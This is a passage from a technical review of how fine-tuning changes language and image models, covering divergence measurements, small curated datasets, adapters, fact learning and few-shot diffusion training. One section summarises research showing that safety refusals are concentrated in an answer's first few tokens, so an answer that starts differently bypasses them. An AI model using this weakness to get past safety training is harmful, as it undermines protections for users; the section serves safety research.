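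In this comparison, the pretrained model continues the chat model's answer. After an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The", both models are most likely to continue with a helpful answer. When it writes from the question alone, a pretrained model may repeat the question or make up new ones. High agreement on the same text therefore doesn't mean the two models would write similar answers.

Ranks also hide changes in probability, since a token can rise from 40% to 95% and stay in first place. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared whole distributions, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions p and q with midpoint m = (p + q)/2, it is

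JS(p, q) = ½ · KL(p ‖ m) + ½ · KL(q ‖ m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is symmetric and lies between 0 and ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), was used to compare the next-token distributions of Qwen2.5-32B with those of two versions trained by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable. On problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for the version trained with DAPO, and at more than 98% for the version trained with SimpleRL, which limits each update more strictly.

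Neither model had been fine-tuned on a small sample. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, which consist mostly of tokens it was already likely to produce, and it uses far more text than a curated sample contains. In one run on a smaller model, Meng and colleagues used 8,192 answers in every training step.

Supervised fine-tuning changes more than reinforcement learning does. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 examples, the divergence was larger, affected more positions and stayed higher throughout the answer. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied Lin and colleagues' ranking method to both kinds of training. Models kept the base model's first choice at 78.9% of positions after supervised fine-tuning and at 95.1% after reinforcement learning. They chose tokens from outside the base model's top three at 5.5% and 0.2% of positions, respectively. In a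 500-token answer, supervised fine-tuning would replace the first choice about 105 times, and reinforcement learning about 25 times.

The near-zero figures depend partly on a sampling cutoff. Meng and colleagues kept only the most probable tokens at each position, adding tokens until their combined probability reached at least 70%. If training raises a token's probability from 75% to 99%, that token is the only one kept in both distributions, so the measured divergence is zero. But when they repeated the measurement without the cutoff, most positions still hardly changed.

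### Measurements after a few hundred examples

Ye and colleagues measured models fine-tuned on 60 to 1,920 factual questions. For questions that the pretrained Llama-3-8B could already answer, they compared the pretrained and fine-tuned models' predictions for the first token of the answer, counting only the fine-tuned model's ten most likely tokens. The KL divergence between the two predictions fell as the training set grew from 60 to 240 examples and then rose again, especially when the training facts were new to the model. Ye and colleagues attribute the high divergence at 60 examples to unstable training. That run had only eight updates, so training briefly on very few examples does not guarantee a small shift.

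They also found that over 70% of the total change in the weights was in about 1% of them. To see which changes mattered, they reset weights to their pretrained values, starting with those that had changed most. For the model trained on 1,920 unfamiliar facts, the results were:

| Weights reset | Share of total change undone | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45% |
| 20% | 92% | 55% |
| 40% | 96% | 55% |
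| 60% | 99% | 1.5% |

Undoing most of the fine-tuning improved the model, but undoing slightly more ruined it. The improvement suggests that the largest changes were mainly harmful. The collapse may come partly from combining weights that no longer work together, but the size of a weight change is still a poor guide to its importance.

### How one early token redirects an answer

A small average change can have large effects because each token a model generates depends on the ones before it. Suppose a base model opens 2% of its answers to a certain kind of request with a refusal, and the adapted model opens 95% that way. From the second token on, the two models make identical predictions when given the same preceding text. Calculated as for the closing question, the KL divergence is about 3.5 nats at the first token and zero at every later position. Over a 300-token answer, the average is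 only 0.012 nats per token, but about 93% of the answers have changed from non-refusals to refusals.

Meng and colleagues tested how much depends on the few positions that do change. They let the base model write, but at each position where the divergence passed a threshold, they drew the token from the reinforcement-learned model. They then did the reverse. On the 2024 AIME problems, the average number of tokens that had to change per answer was:

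| Method | Model that writes | Tokens changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base | 38 (3.9%) | 8% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Trained | 29 (5%) | 26% | about 8% |
| DAPO | Base | 280 (7.8%) | 8% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Trained | 173 (10.1%) | 45% | about 8% |

Substituting a few dozen tokens was enough to create or erase the whole benefit of SimpleRL. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of substitutions, and the first few made a measurable difference. A human reader would consider most of the substituted tokens interchangeable with the originals.

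At positions with high divergence, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. This fits the idea that training selects among continuations to which the base model already assigns high probability. But the experiment used the trained model at every position, so it doesn't show that the base model could have produced the right tokens by itself.

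The base model's uncertainty partly indicates where an adapted model's predictions will differ. *Nudging* (2024) compared base models with their assistant versions and identified positions where the assistant's token was outside the base model's top three. At over 80% of these positions, the base model gave its most likely token a probability below one half, although such low-probability positions made up only 11% of the text. The changes made by reinforcement learning can be less predictable, since DAPO also overrode some of the base model's confident predictions.

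### Safety training and the first few tokens

Refusals are an example of a change concentrated at the start of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that the chat version of Llama-2-7B began 96% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Over the text of harmful answers, the KL divergence between the chat model's predictions and the pretrained model's was much larger at the first few tokens than later.

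The pretrained model gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The model had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training only had to teach it to begin with one. The training examples encourage this shortcut because their writers put refusals at the start of an answer, not after half of a harmful one. Safety training therefore gives little protection when an answer starts differently.

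Later work suggests that this shallowness comes from the training method. Qi and colleagues themselves made the change reach further into the answer by adding examples that start out harmful and then turn into a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained a model in stages and measured how strongly this suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Total suppression was about three times that of standard training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Average suppression over tokens 20 to 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0.

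*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined a model's internal activations instead of its predictions. The researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into an unfinished answer and recorded the activations at that point. A linear classifier could use them to tell harmful from harmless text, and did so more easily as the answer grew longer. The activations therefore still contain information about harm deep into an answer, even if the model's choice of tokens is slow to reflect it.

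### Separating style from deeper changes

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate superficial from deeper changes by their place in the network. The inner layers of a language model turn the text so far into a list of numbers, h. The output layer multiplies h by a matrix W to give each token in the vocabulary a score. Chen and colleagues froze the inner layers of the pretrained Llama-2 models and trained only a correction ΔW, so that the scores became

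(W + ΔW) · h

The training target was the chat version's probability for every token. Such a correction can change which token the model picks in a given internal state, but not how it arrives at that state. The results were:

| Model | Version | Maths problems solved | Truthful, informative answers | Unsafe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Pretrained | 4% | 34% | 66% |
| 7B | New output layer | 14% | 66% | 0% |
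| 7B | Chat | 23% | 68% | 0% |
| 13B | Pretrained | 7% | 23% | 80% |
| 13B | New output layer | 23% | 55% | 0% |
| 13B | Chat | 32% | 71% | 0% |

The new output layer recovered all of the improvement in safety, but on average only 58% of the improvement in maths and 78% of the improvement in truthfulness. It also brought the predictions for roughly the first ten tokens very close to the chat model's, but differences remained later in the answer.

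One maths problem was to find the total cost of three kinds of pastry. The pretrained model added up the prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. With the new output layer, it worked step by step, as the chat model did, and found the right cost for each kind, but it added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The chat model got the correct total, 694. The new output layer apparently supplied the orderly format, which was enough to correct the model's method but not its addition.

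Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that knowledge can be superficial even if a single layer cannot express it. When they trained only the output layer of Olmo 3, the programs were long and the maths scores low, whereas short prompts did much better. These results are compatible because a prompt leaves the weights unchanged but changes the text that the inner layers process, and therefore h. Improving a model's maths can thus take very little information and still require changes throughout its computation.

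### Changes that these measurements miss

Each of these measurements uses a particular set of prompts. A model with near-zero divergence on competition maths may still have changed in how it gives medical advice. Task complexity has the same limitation, because the score covers only one task. An instruction to insult every user is a very short program, but it would alter almost every answer the model gives. A short program or a small divergence is therefore no evidence that the model has changed only in the ways the curator intended.

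Averages also hide rare outputs. If training raises the probability of a dangerous token from one in a million to one in a thousand, the KL divergence at that position is only about 0.006 nats, which looks like no change. But over a million answers, the expected number of occurrences rises from one to a thousand.

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025) point out in *TuCo* that fine-tuning can change a network's internal values considerably without affecting the next token, and that these values may still influence later tokens. Their method runs each layer of the pretrained and fine-tuned models on the same internal values and treats the difference between the outputs as the contribution of fine-tuning. Increasing this contribution by 25% in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 raised its agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. Differences inside the network can therefore affect the opinions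 a model expresses in ways that a test of style or maths would not detect.

The measurements also don't show how long a shift will last, since none of them includes further training. A prompt and a small fine-tuning set can be programs of similar length with similar scores, but only fine-tuning stores the new behaviour in the weights, where later updates can overwrite it. A shift concentrated in a few tokens might be easy to remove, because later training might have to reverse only a handful of predictions, or it might persist, because unrelated data might rarely affect those predictions.

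## Experiments on how many examples a shift takes

The number of examples needed to shift a model's outputs depends mostly on what the curator wants to change. A few dozen can be enough to change tone or format, while scores on mathematics problems can keep rising through thousands of examples. The first experiments with small datasets mostly measured tone and format, which made small datasets look more powerful than they did in later tests.

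### Early results with 80 and 1,000 texts

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer sensitive questions in line with a written set of values. Their dataset had 80 questions, and a professional writer wrote the answers, which were 40 to 340 words long. Seventy questions covered broad subjects such as history and technology. The other ten covered subjects on which the model had done badly, such as what makes a person beautiful.

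Raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the intended position, without knowing which model had written it. The fine-tuned models scored higher than the base models in all eight categories, and the gain grew with model size, up to 175 billion parameters. Some gains were small, with the average rating rising from 2.98 to 3.40 for questions about sex and from 3.26 to 3.47 for questions about terrorism. On most tests of general ability, the largest model stayed within 1% of its original accuracy.

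For comparison, Solaiman and Dennison trained other copies of GPT-3 on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. On an automatic measure of toxicity, these copies scored between the base models and the models trained on the 80 answers, so part of the improvement came from clean prose alone. But the passages were not questions and answers, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the values in the 80 answers from the effect of their format.

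The choice of 80 examples came from trial runs on the largest model. Punctuation, answer length and the rate of answering the question mostly stopped improving at about 60 examples. These measures describe the form of an answer, so they don't show how many examples the change in values needed.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, or about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 examples from online forums and how-to guides and wrote or edited the rest, keeping the questions varied and the style of the answers uniform. Human judges compared LIMA's answers with those of other assistants on 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA's answer or saw no clear difference 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against OpenAI's DaVinci003. LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

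None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained a conversation with follow-up questions, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten live conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added just 30 dialogues and trained again from the base model, it failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirteen examples of declining a harmful request worked less well. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent.

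Zhou and colleagues also varied the number of examples, using a smaller 7-billion-parameter model. Training it on up to 16 times as many questions and answers from the forum network Stack Exchange did not raise its scores. They took this as evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis. But the scores were ChatGPT's ratings of each answer's helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6, and such ratings depend heavily on style.

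### Scores that keep rising

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tests with right answers instead. They trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and others on 1,000 examples of a specific task, then measured accuracy on that task. They also asked GPT-4o which model's answers were better:

| Task | Accuracy, LIMA examples | Accuracy, task examples | LIMA answers judged better | Task answers judged better |
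|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Two-step factual questions (SubQA) | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On the maths problems, GPT-4o nearly always preferred the less accurate model, which was right less than a third as often as the other, but on the factual questions it preferred the more accurate one. Flat helpfulness ratings are therefore weak evidence that a model's abilities have stopped improving.

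Accuracy itself kept rising as Raghavendra and colleagues increased the number of task examples from 100 to as many as 10,000, in models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families. On maths, coding, factual questions and instruction following, it roughly followed a power law,

accuracy ∝ D^(1/b)

where D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each curve. Each tenfold increase in examples then multiplies accuracy by the same factor. If b were 5, the factor would be about 1.6, which would take a model from 30% to 47%. The law can only describe a limited range, since accuracy cannot exceed 100% and is often above zero before any fine-tuning. Larger models gained more from extra examples than smaller ones did.

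To see what the extra examples improved, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes fell with the first 100 examples and then levelled off, while mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling up to the full 7,500 maths examples. The total number of mistakes correlated closely with the number of reasoning mistakes (r² = 0.98) and almost as closely with the number of formatting mistakes (r² = 0.93). Part of the correlation with reasoning mistakes is automatic, because a wrong answer to a maths problem usually contains one.

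These experiments support a narrower version of LIMA's conclusion, in which about 100 examples can settle the form of an answer and the value of further examples depends on the task. Raghavendra and colleagues also infer that pretraining does not supply all of a model's capabilities, but scores can also rise because the model gets better at using the capabilities it already has. As *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* notes, a well-designed prompt can also adapt a pretrained model to complex tasks, and prompting does not change the model's weights.

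### Small datasets for mathematical reasoning

In early 2025, two groups applied LIMA's approach to competition mathematics. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues selected 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000 for difficulty, variety and quality, and paired each with a long worked solution from one of Google's reasoning models. Trained on these, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 50% of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME competition, and 57% when the program made it continue each time its reasoning ended too soon. *LIMO* reached 57% on the same competition with 817 examples and the same starting model.

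The starting model matters because it was the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5, which its developer had already trained on a great deal of mathematics. The new examples mainly showed it how to reason at length and check its own steps. Each also contained far more text than a typical chat example, so 1,000 of them provided a larger training signal than LIMA's 1,000 did. Both results fit a selection account, in which the model already had the components of the skill, but neither shows that 1,000 examples would do the same for a model with less mathematical training.

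### Traits, transformations and arbitrary tables

Gröger and colleagues made it easier to test whether training selects an ability the model already has or teaches a new one. They trained what they call a shift adapter, which adds one fixed list of numbers to the internal values at each layer. The addition is the same for every input, so any difference between the answers to two inputs has to be computed by the frozen base model. If such an adapter works on new inputs, the base model must already have had most of the necessary ability.

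The experiments covered three kinds of behaviour. Traits apply in the same way to every answer, such as writing in French, using bullet points or talking like a pirate. Transformations apply a simple rule to the input, such as repeating its last word. Maps pair inputs with answers arbitrarily, so a model can learn the pairs only from the examples. In the lookup task, for instance, the first letter of the input determined which of 26 unrelated words was the correct answer.

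For traits and transformations, Gröger and colleagues trained on 8, 32 or 80 examples, drawn at random, and tested on 200 others. They divided the gain at each smaller size by the gain at 80 examples:

| Model | Traits, 8 examples | Traits, 32 | Transformations, 8 | Transformations, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30% | 60% | 72% | 91% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70% | 88% | 65% | 95% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 49% | 80% | 69% | 93% |
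| Gemma-2-2B | 72% | 94% | 67% | 88% |
| All four | 59% | 83% | 68% | 92% |

For traits, the choice of model mattered about as much as the number of examples. Gemma did better with 8 examples than Qwen did with 32. The percentages are relative to the gain from 80 examples, so if more examples would have increased that gain, 32 examples captured less than 83% of what fine-tuning could achieve. All four models are small, with at most 3 billion parameters.

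With 8 examples, small LoRA adapters, which can treat each input differently, kept 71% of their gain on traits and 66% on transformations. The result therefore does not depend on the unusual form of the shift adapter.

Gröger and colleagues also tested whether the adapters had learned the behaviour or the particular examples. For each trait, they trained three shift adapters on separate sets of 8 examples and averaged them. The average kept 59% of the gain from full training, compared with 47% for a single adapter. Averaging cancels what is specific to each set and keeps what the sets have in common, so the three adapters must have learned partly the same thing.

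Results on the lookup task were very different. After training on examples for 8 of the 26 letters, the shift adapters gave the right word 28% of the time for those letters and 0.1% of the time for the other 18. LoRA scored 48% and 0%. The near-zero scores were expected, because the pairings were arbitrary and the missing ones could not be guessed. The low scores on the trained letters are more informative, because they show that eight examples, which gave most of the gain on a transformation, did not reliably teach even the pairings they contained.

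More examples can teach more pairings, up to the adapter's capacity. Shift adapters learned 99 of 100 entries and 205 of 250, but only 115 of 500, because the larger tables exceeded their capacity. LoRA, which has far more parameters, still answered 95% of the 500-entry table correctly. Arbitrary content therefore needs more examples as the amount of content grows, whereas one trait needs a few dozen examples however many prompts it applies to.

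### Learning new facts

Real facts behave much like the entries of the lookup table. Ye and colleagues, whose models answered factual questions best after training on 240 examples, first sorted the facts by how often the pretrained model got them right. One group contained facts that the model never got right, even after repeated attempts with differently worded prompts. After fine-tuning on 1,920 facts from this group, Llama-3-8B correctly answered 1.75% of questions about other facts in the group, and the 70-billion-parameter version correctly answered 3.7%.

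Training on unfamiliar facts did not help Llama-3-8B answer questions about other facts it lacked, and it made the model less reliable on facts it already had. After this training, the model correctly answered 83% of the questions it had originally answered most reliably, compared with 93% after training on 1,920 well-known facts.

Whether a model can learn and use the facts that are in the examples is a different question. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after the end of Llama-3-8B's pretraining data, and wrote two questions about each. The direct question asked for the fact itself, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The two-step question needed that fact and an older one, such as who that artist's father is. They taught the events to the pretrained model and to a version that they had first trained on 2,700 other factual questions,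 many of which needed two steps:

| Model | How it received the events | Direct questions | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Not at all | 8% | 12% |
| Pretrained | Fine-tuning | 65% | 37% |
| Pretrained | In the prompt | 49% | 34% |
| Trained on questions | Not at all | 32% | 27% |
| Trained on questions | Fine-tuning | 81% | 55% |
| Trained on questions | In the prompt | 86% | 71% |

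Scores on the direct questions after fine-tuning mostly measure memorization, because the training examples used the same questions. The two-step questions are a better test, and the results show that fine-tuning on 100 facts can teach a model knowledge that it can combine with what it already knows. This contradicts the strongest version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, in which all knowledge comes from pretraining.

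Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that training a model on reasoning first makes it better at absorbing new facts, but their fine-tuning results hardly support this. Learning the events raised the two-step score by 25 points in the pretrained model and by 28 in the model trained on reasoning first, a difference well within the noise of a 100-question test. The reasoning training had already put the second model 15 points ahead. The evidence is stronger when the event is in the prompt, where the gains were 22 and 44 points, respectively.

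The form of the examples mattered too. When the pretrained model received the same hundred facts about events as plain text instead of questions and answers, it answered only 16% of the two-step questions, barely more than before.

### Does the line between selecting and teaching hold?

At one extreme, the examples identify something the model can already do, and the model applies it to inputs that no example covered. Gains in answer format level off after about 60 to 100 examples, and for a trait or a simple transformation, 32 examples produce most of the gain that 80 do. At the other extreme are arbitrary pairings and new facts, where examples help only with the content they include.

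Mathematics is an intermediate case. A model can improve without seeing every possible problem, so the examples teach more than a list of answers, but 7,500 examples still gave better results than 1,000. The model may be learning new reasoning steps, or it may already know the steps and be learning to choose them more consistently. Comparing dataset sizes cannot show which explanation is right, because the score would rise gradually in either case.

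Pretraining checkpoints allow a more direct test because a model can be compared before and after an ability forms. Gröger and colleagues trained adapters on 160 examples at successive pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B to make it answer in each of 42 non-Latin scripts, such as Thai and Bengali. They counted a script as a success if most answers used it and were neither too short nor too repetitive. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA worked for 40 or 41 scripts, two demonstrations in the prompt worked for 16, and shift adapters worked for 5 or 6. After 105 billion tokens, shift adapters worked for as many scripts as LoRA.

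At the early checkpoint, 160 examples and a flexible adapter produced a behaviour that a fixed push could not. Gröger and colleagues conclude that LoRA added what the base model lacked. This may be too strong, because the model had seen some text in these scripts and could already produce 16 of them when prompted. The test also checked only which script the answers used, not whether they made sense, and writing in Thai characters is easier than writing good Thai. Still, the results show that the same behaviour, trained with the same number of examples, can be new to a model at one stage of pretraining and already present but unused at a later one.

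The model assigns Thai text a nonzero probability at every checkpoint, even the early one. Pretraining changes how much the model must learn from the examples to write Thai.

### What selection adds over random examples

Curated datasets are often compared with much larger ones, so it is unclear whether the curation or the small size made the difference. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the size fixed. They trained one copy of their smaller model on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers that had passed their filters for quality and style, and another on 2,000 unfiltered answers. On a scale from 1 to 6, ChatGPT rated the first model's responses half a point higher on average. Increasing the filtered dataset up to 16-fold had not raised the average rating at all.

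Zhou and colleagues also compared 2,000 Stack Exchange answers with 2,000 wikiHow articles, which were also well written but all answered how-to questions. The more varied Stack Exchange set gave better results. However, as they point out, the two sites differ in other ways, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

The *s1* experiments included a matched comparison for reasoning. All the models started from the same version of Qwen2.5:

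| Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 selected | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| 1,000 random | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

The thousand selected examples did about as well as the full pool and better than a thousand random ones on all three tests. The largest gap between the selected and random sets, 13 points on the AIME, is also the least certain because it amounts to only four problems. On MATH500, the random set came within three points of the selected one, so most of the ability that test measures did not depend on careful selection.

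For factual questions, examples of intermediate difficulty worked best. Ye and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 1,920 examples in every case and varied only how often the model had already got the facts right. It scored 45% after training on facts it had never got right, 54% after training on facts it had nearly always got right, and 58% after training on facts it had got right between a quarter and half of the time. Because difficulty depends on the model, a set of facts that is ideal for one base model may be too easy or too hard for another.

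These comparisons involve two kinds of curation. One, filtering for quality, changes the target distribution q itself. Two thousand unfiltered forum answers are a good sample of a distribution that includes rude, careless and unhelpful answers. In Solaiman and Dennison's first attempt, one of them wrote the examples, and the model's answers were no better than hers. A professional writer's examples worked better because they represented a better target.

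Choosing examples for difficulty or variety can instead make a sample of the same size more informative about a fixed target. This helps less when the target is narrow and consistent. Gröger and colleagues chose their 32 examples of each trait at random and still obtained most of the gain, because every example of a trait like writing in French demonstrates the same thing.

The number of examples is also hard to interpret without knowing how many times training went through them and how the researchers chose when to stop. Ye and colleagues went through each dataset once, in batches of 8, so 1,920 examples produced 240 updates to the weights. Zhou and colleagues went through their 1,000 examples repeatedly and picked the best stopping point by hand, between the fifth and tenth pass, which amounts to roughly 160 to 310 updates. They could not rely on falling held-out probability, the usual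 sign of overfitting, because as training went on the model gave lower probability to held-out Stack Exchange answers while its own answers got better ratings.

### Image generators and thousands of pictures

Emu, an image generator from Meta, is the closest counterpart to LIMA. Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023) pretrained a diffusion model on 1.1 billion captioned pictures, then fine-tuned it on about 2,000 photographs. They narrowed the candidates with automatic filters, and people with an eye for composition, light and colour made the final selection. In side-by-side comparisons, judges found the fine-tuned model's pictures more attractive than the pretrained model's 82.9% of the time.

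The result shows that a small sample can strongly shift the look of a model's pictures across a wide range of subjects, most of which are not in the sample. It does not show how much the careful selection contributed, because the comparison was with the model before fine-tuning, not with one trained on 2,000 randomly chosen photographs. Judges who see one picture from each model also cannot tell whether the fine-tuned model's pictures have become more alike.

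Moving an image generator to a new subject usually takes more pictures. In *DiffFit*, Xie, Yao and colleagues (2023) adapted a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, a broad collection of photographs, to eight narrower collections, including food, birds, flowers, cars and paintings. The full collections range from about 8,000 to more than 100,000 pictures, so none is small by the standards this report uses for language models.

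DiffFit freezes most of the network and trains only its bias terms, normalisation layers, category labels and some new scaling factors, which make existing signals stronger or weaker. Xie and colleagues compared it with other methods by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures after another network has reduced each picture to a list of features. Lower is better:

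| Method | Parameters trained | Average FID |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 16.59 |
| Bias terms (BitFit) | 0.09% | 16.82 |
| DiffFit | 0.12% | 15.39 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.17% | 81.25 |

DiffFit did better than full fine-tuning on five of the eight collections, with its largest lead on the paintings, and worse on the other three. LoRA's very poor score is probably due more to this set-up than to the method, since LoRA is now a standard way to adapt image generators.

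Like the shift adapter, DiffFit matched or beat full fine-tuning while training very few parameters. In both cases, the base model supplies nearly all of the computation, and training adjusts how strongly the model uses each of its parts. Xie and colleagues offer a theorem in support of DiffFit, but it assumes that the new pictures are a simple linear rescaling of the old ones. This assumption simplifies the proof but is unlikely to hold exactly for flowers and paintings.

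A method that trains few parameters may still use many examples. Training in these experiments ran for 24,000 steps with 256 pictures in each, or about 6 million viewings. Xie and colleagues also used DiffFit to double the width and height of the model's pictures by training on ImageNet, which contains over a million photographs. FID cannot distinguish learning from copying, because a generator that reproduced the reference pictures would get a perfect score. This limitation matters more as datasets shrink.

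### Image generators and a handful of pictures

Many people fine-tune image generators on a few pictures, for example to place their own dog in new scenes. A common method is DreamBooth, which trains most of the network to reconstruct those pictures, with an extra loss term to preserve its ability to generate other dogs. With so few examples, when training stops can matter more than which pictures the user chose.

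Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diffusion Models' Corruption Stage in Few-Shot Fine-tuning*, measured how closely pictures generated by Stable Diffusion v1.5 resembled the training pictures during few-shot fine-tuning, using features from DINO, an image-recognition network. Resemblance rose quickly, fell as noisy patterns appeared in the pictures, then rose again. By the end, the model could produce only copies of the training pictures. With more training pictures, the noisy stage, which they call corruption, began later and was less severe.

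Wu and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of training on one picture, x′. The generator receives a noisy picture x_t, made by shrinking a clean picture by a factor √a and adding noise, and has to estimate the clean one. Suppose the fine-tuned model expects clean pictures to be spread around x′ with standard deviation s. Its best estimate is then

x̂₀ = x′ + k · (x_t − √a · x′), where k = √a · s² / (a · s² + 1 − a)

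The part in brackets is everything in the noisy picture that the training picture does not account for, including the noise. The factor k determines how much of it stays in the estimate. At a = 0.5, k is 1.36 if s is 5, so the model amplifies the noise. If s is 0.1, k is 0.014, so the input has almost no effect and the model returns x′.

In this account, the pretrained model avoids the problem because it has learned a huge variety of pictures and can nearly always find one that explains the input well, so the term in brackets is small. Fine-tuning quickly narrows that variety to the training pictures, which causes first corruption and then memorisation. At first s is still large, so noise gets through. As training continues, s shrinks, the noise disappears, and only copies of the training pictures are left.

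Two tests support the account. Wu and colleagues gave the models a uniform, noise-free image labelled as coming from the noisiest stage. The pretrained model left it almost unchanged, while models fine-tuned on one or five pictures turned it into one of their training pictures. They also added extra noise to a small region of a picture. The pretrained model removed this noise, but the fine-tuned model left it in place. The formula only roughly describes a network with hundreds of millions of weights, and it treats the spread s as a single number for the whole picture.

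Their remedy keeps the model from becoming overconfident too early in fine-tuning. They treat some weights as random quantities, so each step trains a slightly different version of the network, and they penalise the distribution of those weights for moving away from the pretrained values. The method improved image quality, resemblance to the subject and variety with DreamBooth, LoRA and another fine-tuning method, and it adds no computation when the finished model generates pictures. A stronger penalty holds the model closer to its pretrained weights, which makes the pictures more varied but less like the subject.

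Guidance by an estimated density ratio leaves the network's weights unchanged, so it avoids this kind of damage, but it needs enough examples to estimate the ratio. In ordinary fine-tuning, the generated pictures closely resemble the training pictures twice, first early in training, when the model can still put the dog in a new scene, and again at the end, when it can only copy. A user who tracks only the resemblance score could easily choose the wrong version of the model. Comparing the generated pictures with one another, as well as with the originals, would reveal the difference.

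## Experiments on how far a shift spreads beyond the examples

Some behaviours appear only on prompts like those in the examples, but training on some flawed or merely odd examples also changes a model's answers on subjects the examples don't mention. The number of examples explains little of this difference, because it is the same in many of the comparisons below.

### Boxed answers

Mathematical solutions often end with the answer in a box. De la Fuente and Conmy used this habit as a stand-in for behaviours that a developer might want in every answer, such as a customer-service assistant always naming its company. GPT-4.1 wrote 150 elementary word problems with short worked solutions, each ending in a boxed answer. They fine-tuned the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on this set with LoRA, going through it ten times. When they then asked the model roughly 350 questions on other subjects,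 such as gifts, food and technical help, it boxed only 10.3% of its answers.

They repeated the training with one fixed sentence added at the start of every solution and nothing else changed. All the main figures are averages over three runs:

| Sentence added to each training answer | Other answers boxed |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| Various unrelated sentences | 21.5–24.7% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
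| "This is one question from a larger set of problems" | 62.5% |
| A statement that the final answer always goes in a box | 94.5% |
| The same statement, with no training on the boxed answer itself | 97.4% |

In the last row, the researchers left the boxed answer out of the training loss, so training never directly raised the probability of a box. The model learned to write the statement and then continued in line with it, as models do after the opening words of a refusal. The statement doesn't have to come first. A related model trained on 750 examples that placed the statement anywhere in the first five sentences boxed 95.6% of its other answers.

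The result for the sentence about "a larger set of problems" is harder to explain. De la Fuente and Conmy suggest only that it may encourage the model to treat any prompt as a problem with a formatted answer. Alternatively, any fixed opening may act as a cue. If the fine-tuned model begins its gift advice with the same sentence as its maths solutions, the text so far resembles the training data, where a box always followed. But a cue alone would not explain why some unrelated sentences worked nearly three times as well as others.

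Stating the rule raised the rate by 84 points compared with adding nothing, but by 32 to 73 points compared with adding an unrelated sentence. Without the unrelated-sentence control, the researchers would have credited the whole 84-point gain to the meaning of the statement.

### Reasons in the examples

The statement about boxes is more a rule than a reason. A second experiment used fuller reasons, with 2,500 answers to everyday questions that involve animals. In one version of the answers, GPT-4.1 made the concern for animals explicit. In another, it kept the same advice but replaced the moral reasons with practical ones. For example, both versions recommend moving a harmless spider outdoors, one because spiders may have experiences that matter morally and the other because it avoids a mess.

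On 200 new prompts, models trained on the explicit version expressed more concern for animals than models trained on the practical version. They still answered coding and science questions normally, so the behaviour spread to new situations but not to irrelevant ones. The comparison is weaker evidence that giving reasons helps than it looks, because the score measures expressed concern, which the explicit examples demonstrate and the practical ones leave out.

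Who wrote the reasons also affected abilities unrelated to the examples. Before training, the student model, Qwen3.5-4B, correctly answered 73–74% of the questions in GPQA, a set of hard science problems. Its score fell to 57–60% after it trained on reasons written by GPT-4.1 or Anthropic's Sonnet 5, but only to 67–69% after it trained on reasons written by itself or a larger Qwen model. The stronger teacher models' reasons lowered the score more, apparently because their writing was less like the student's own.

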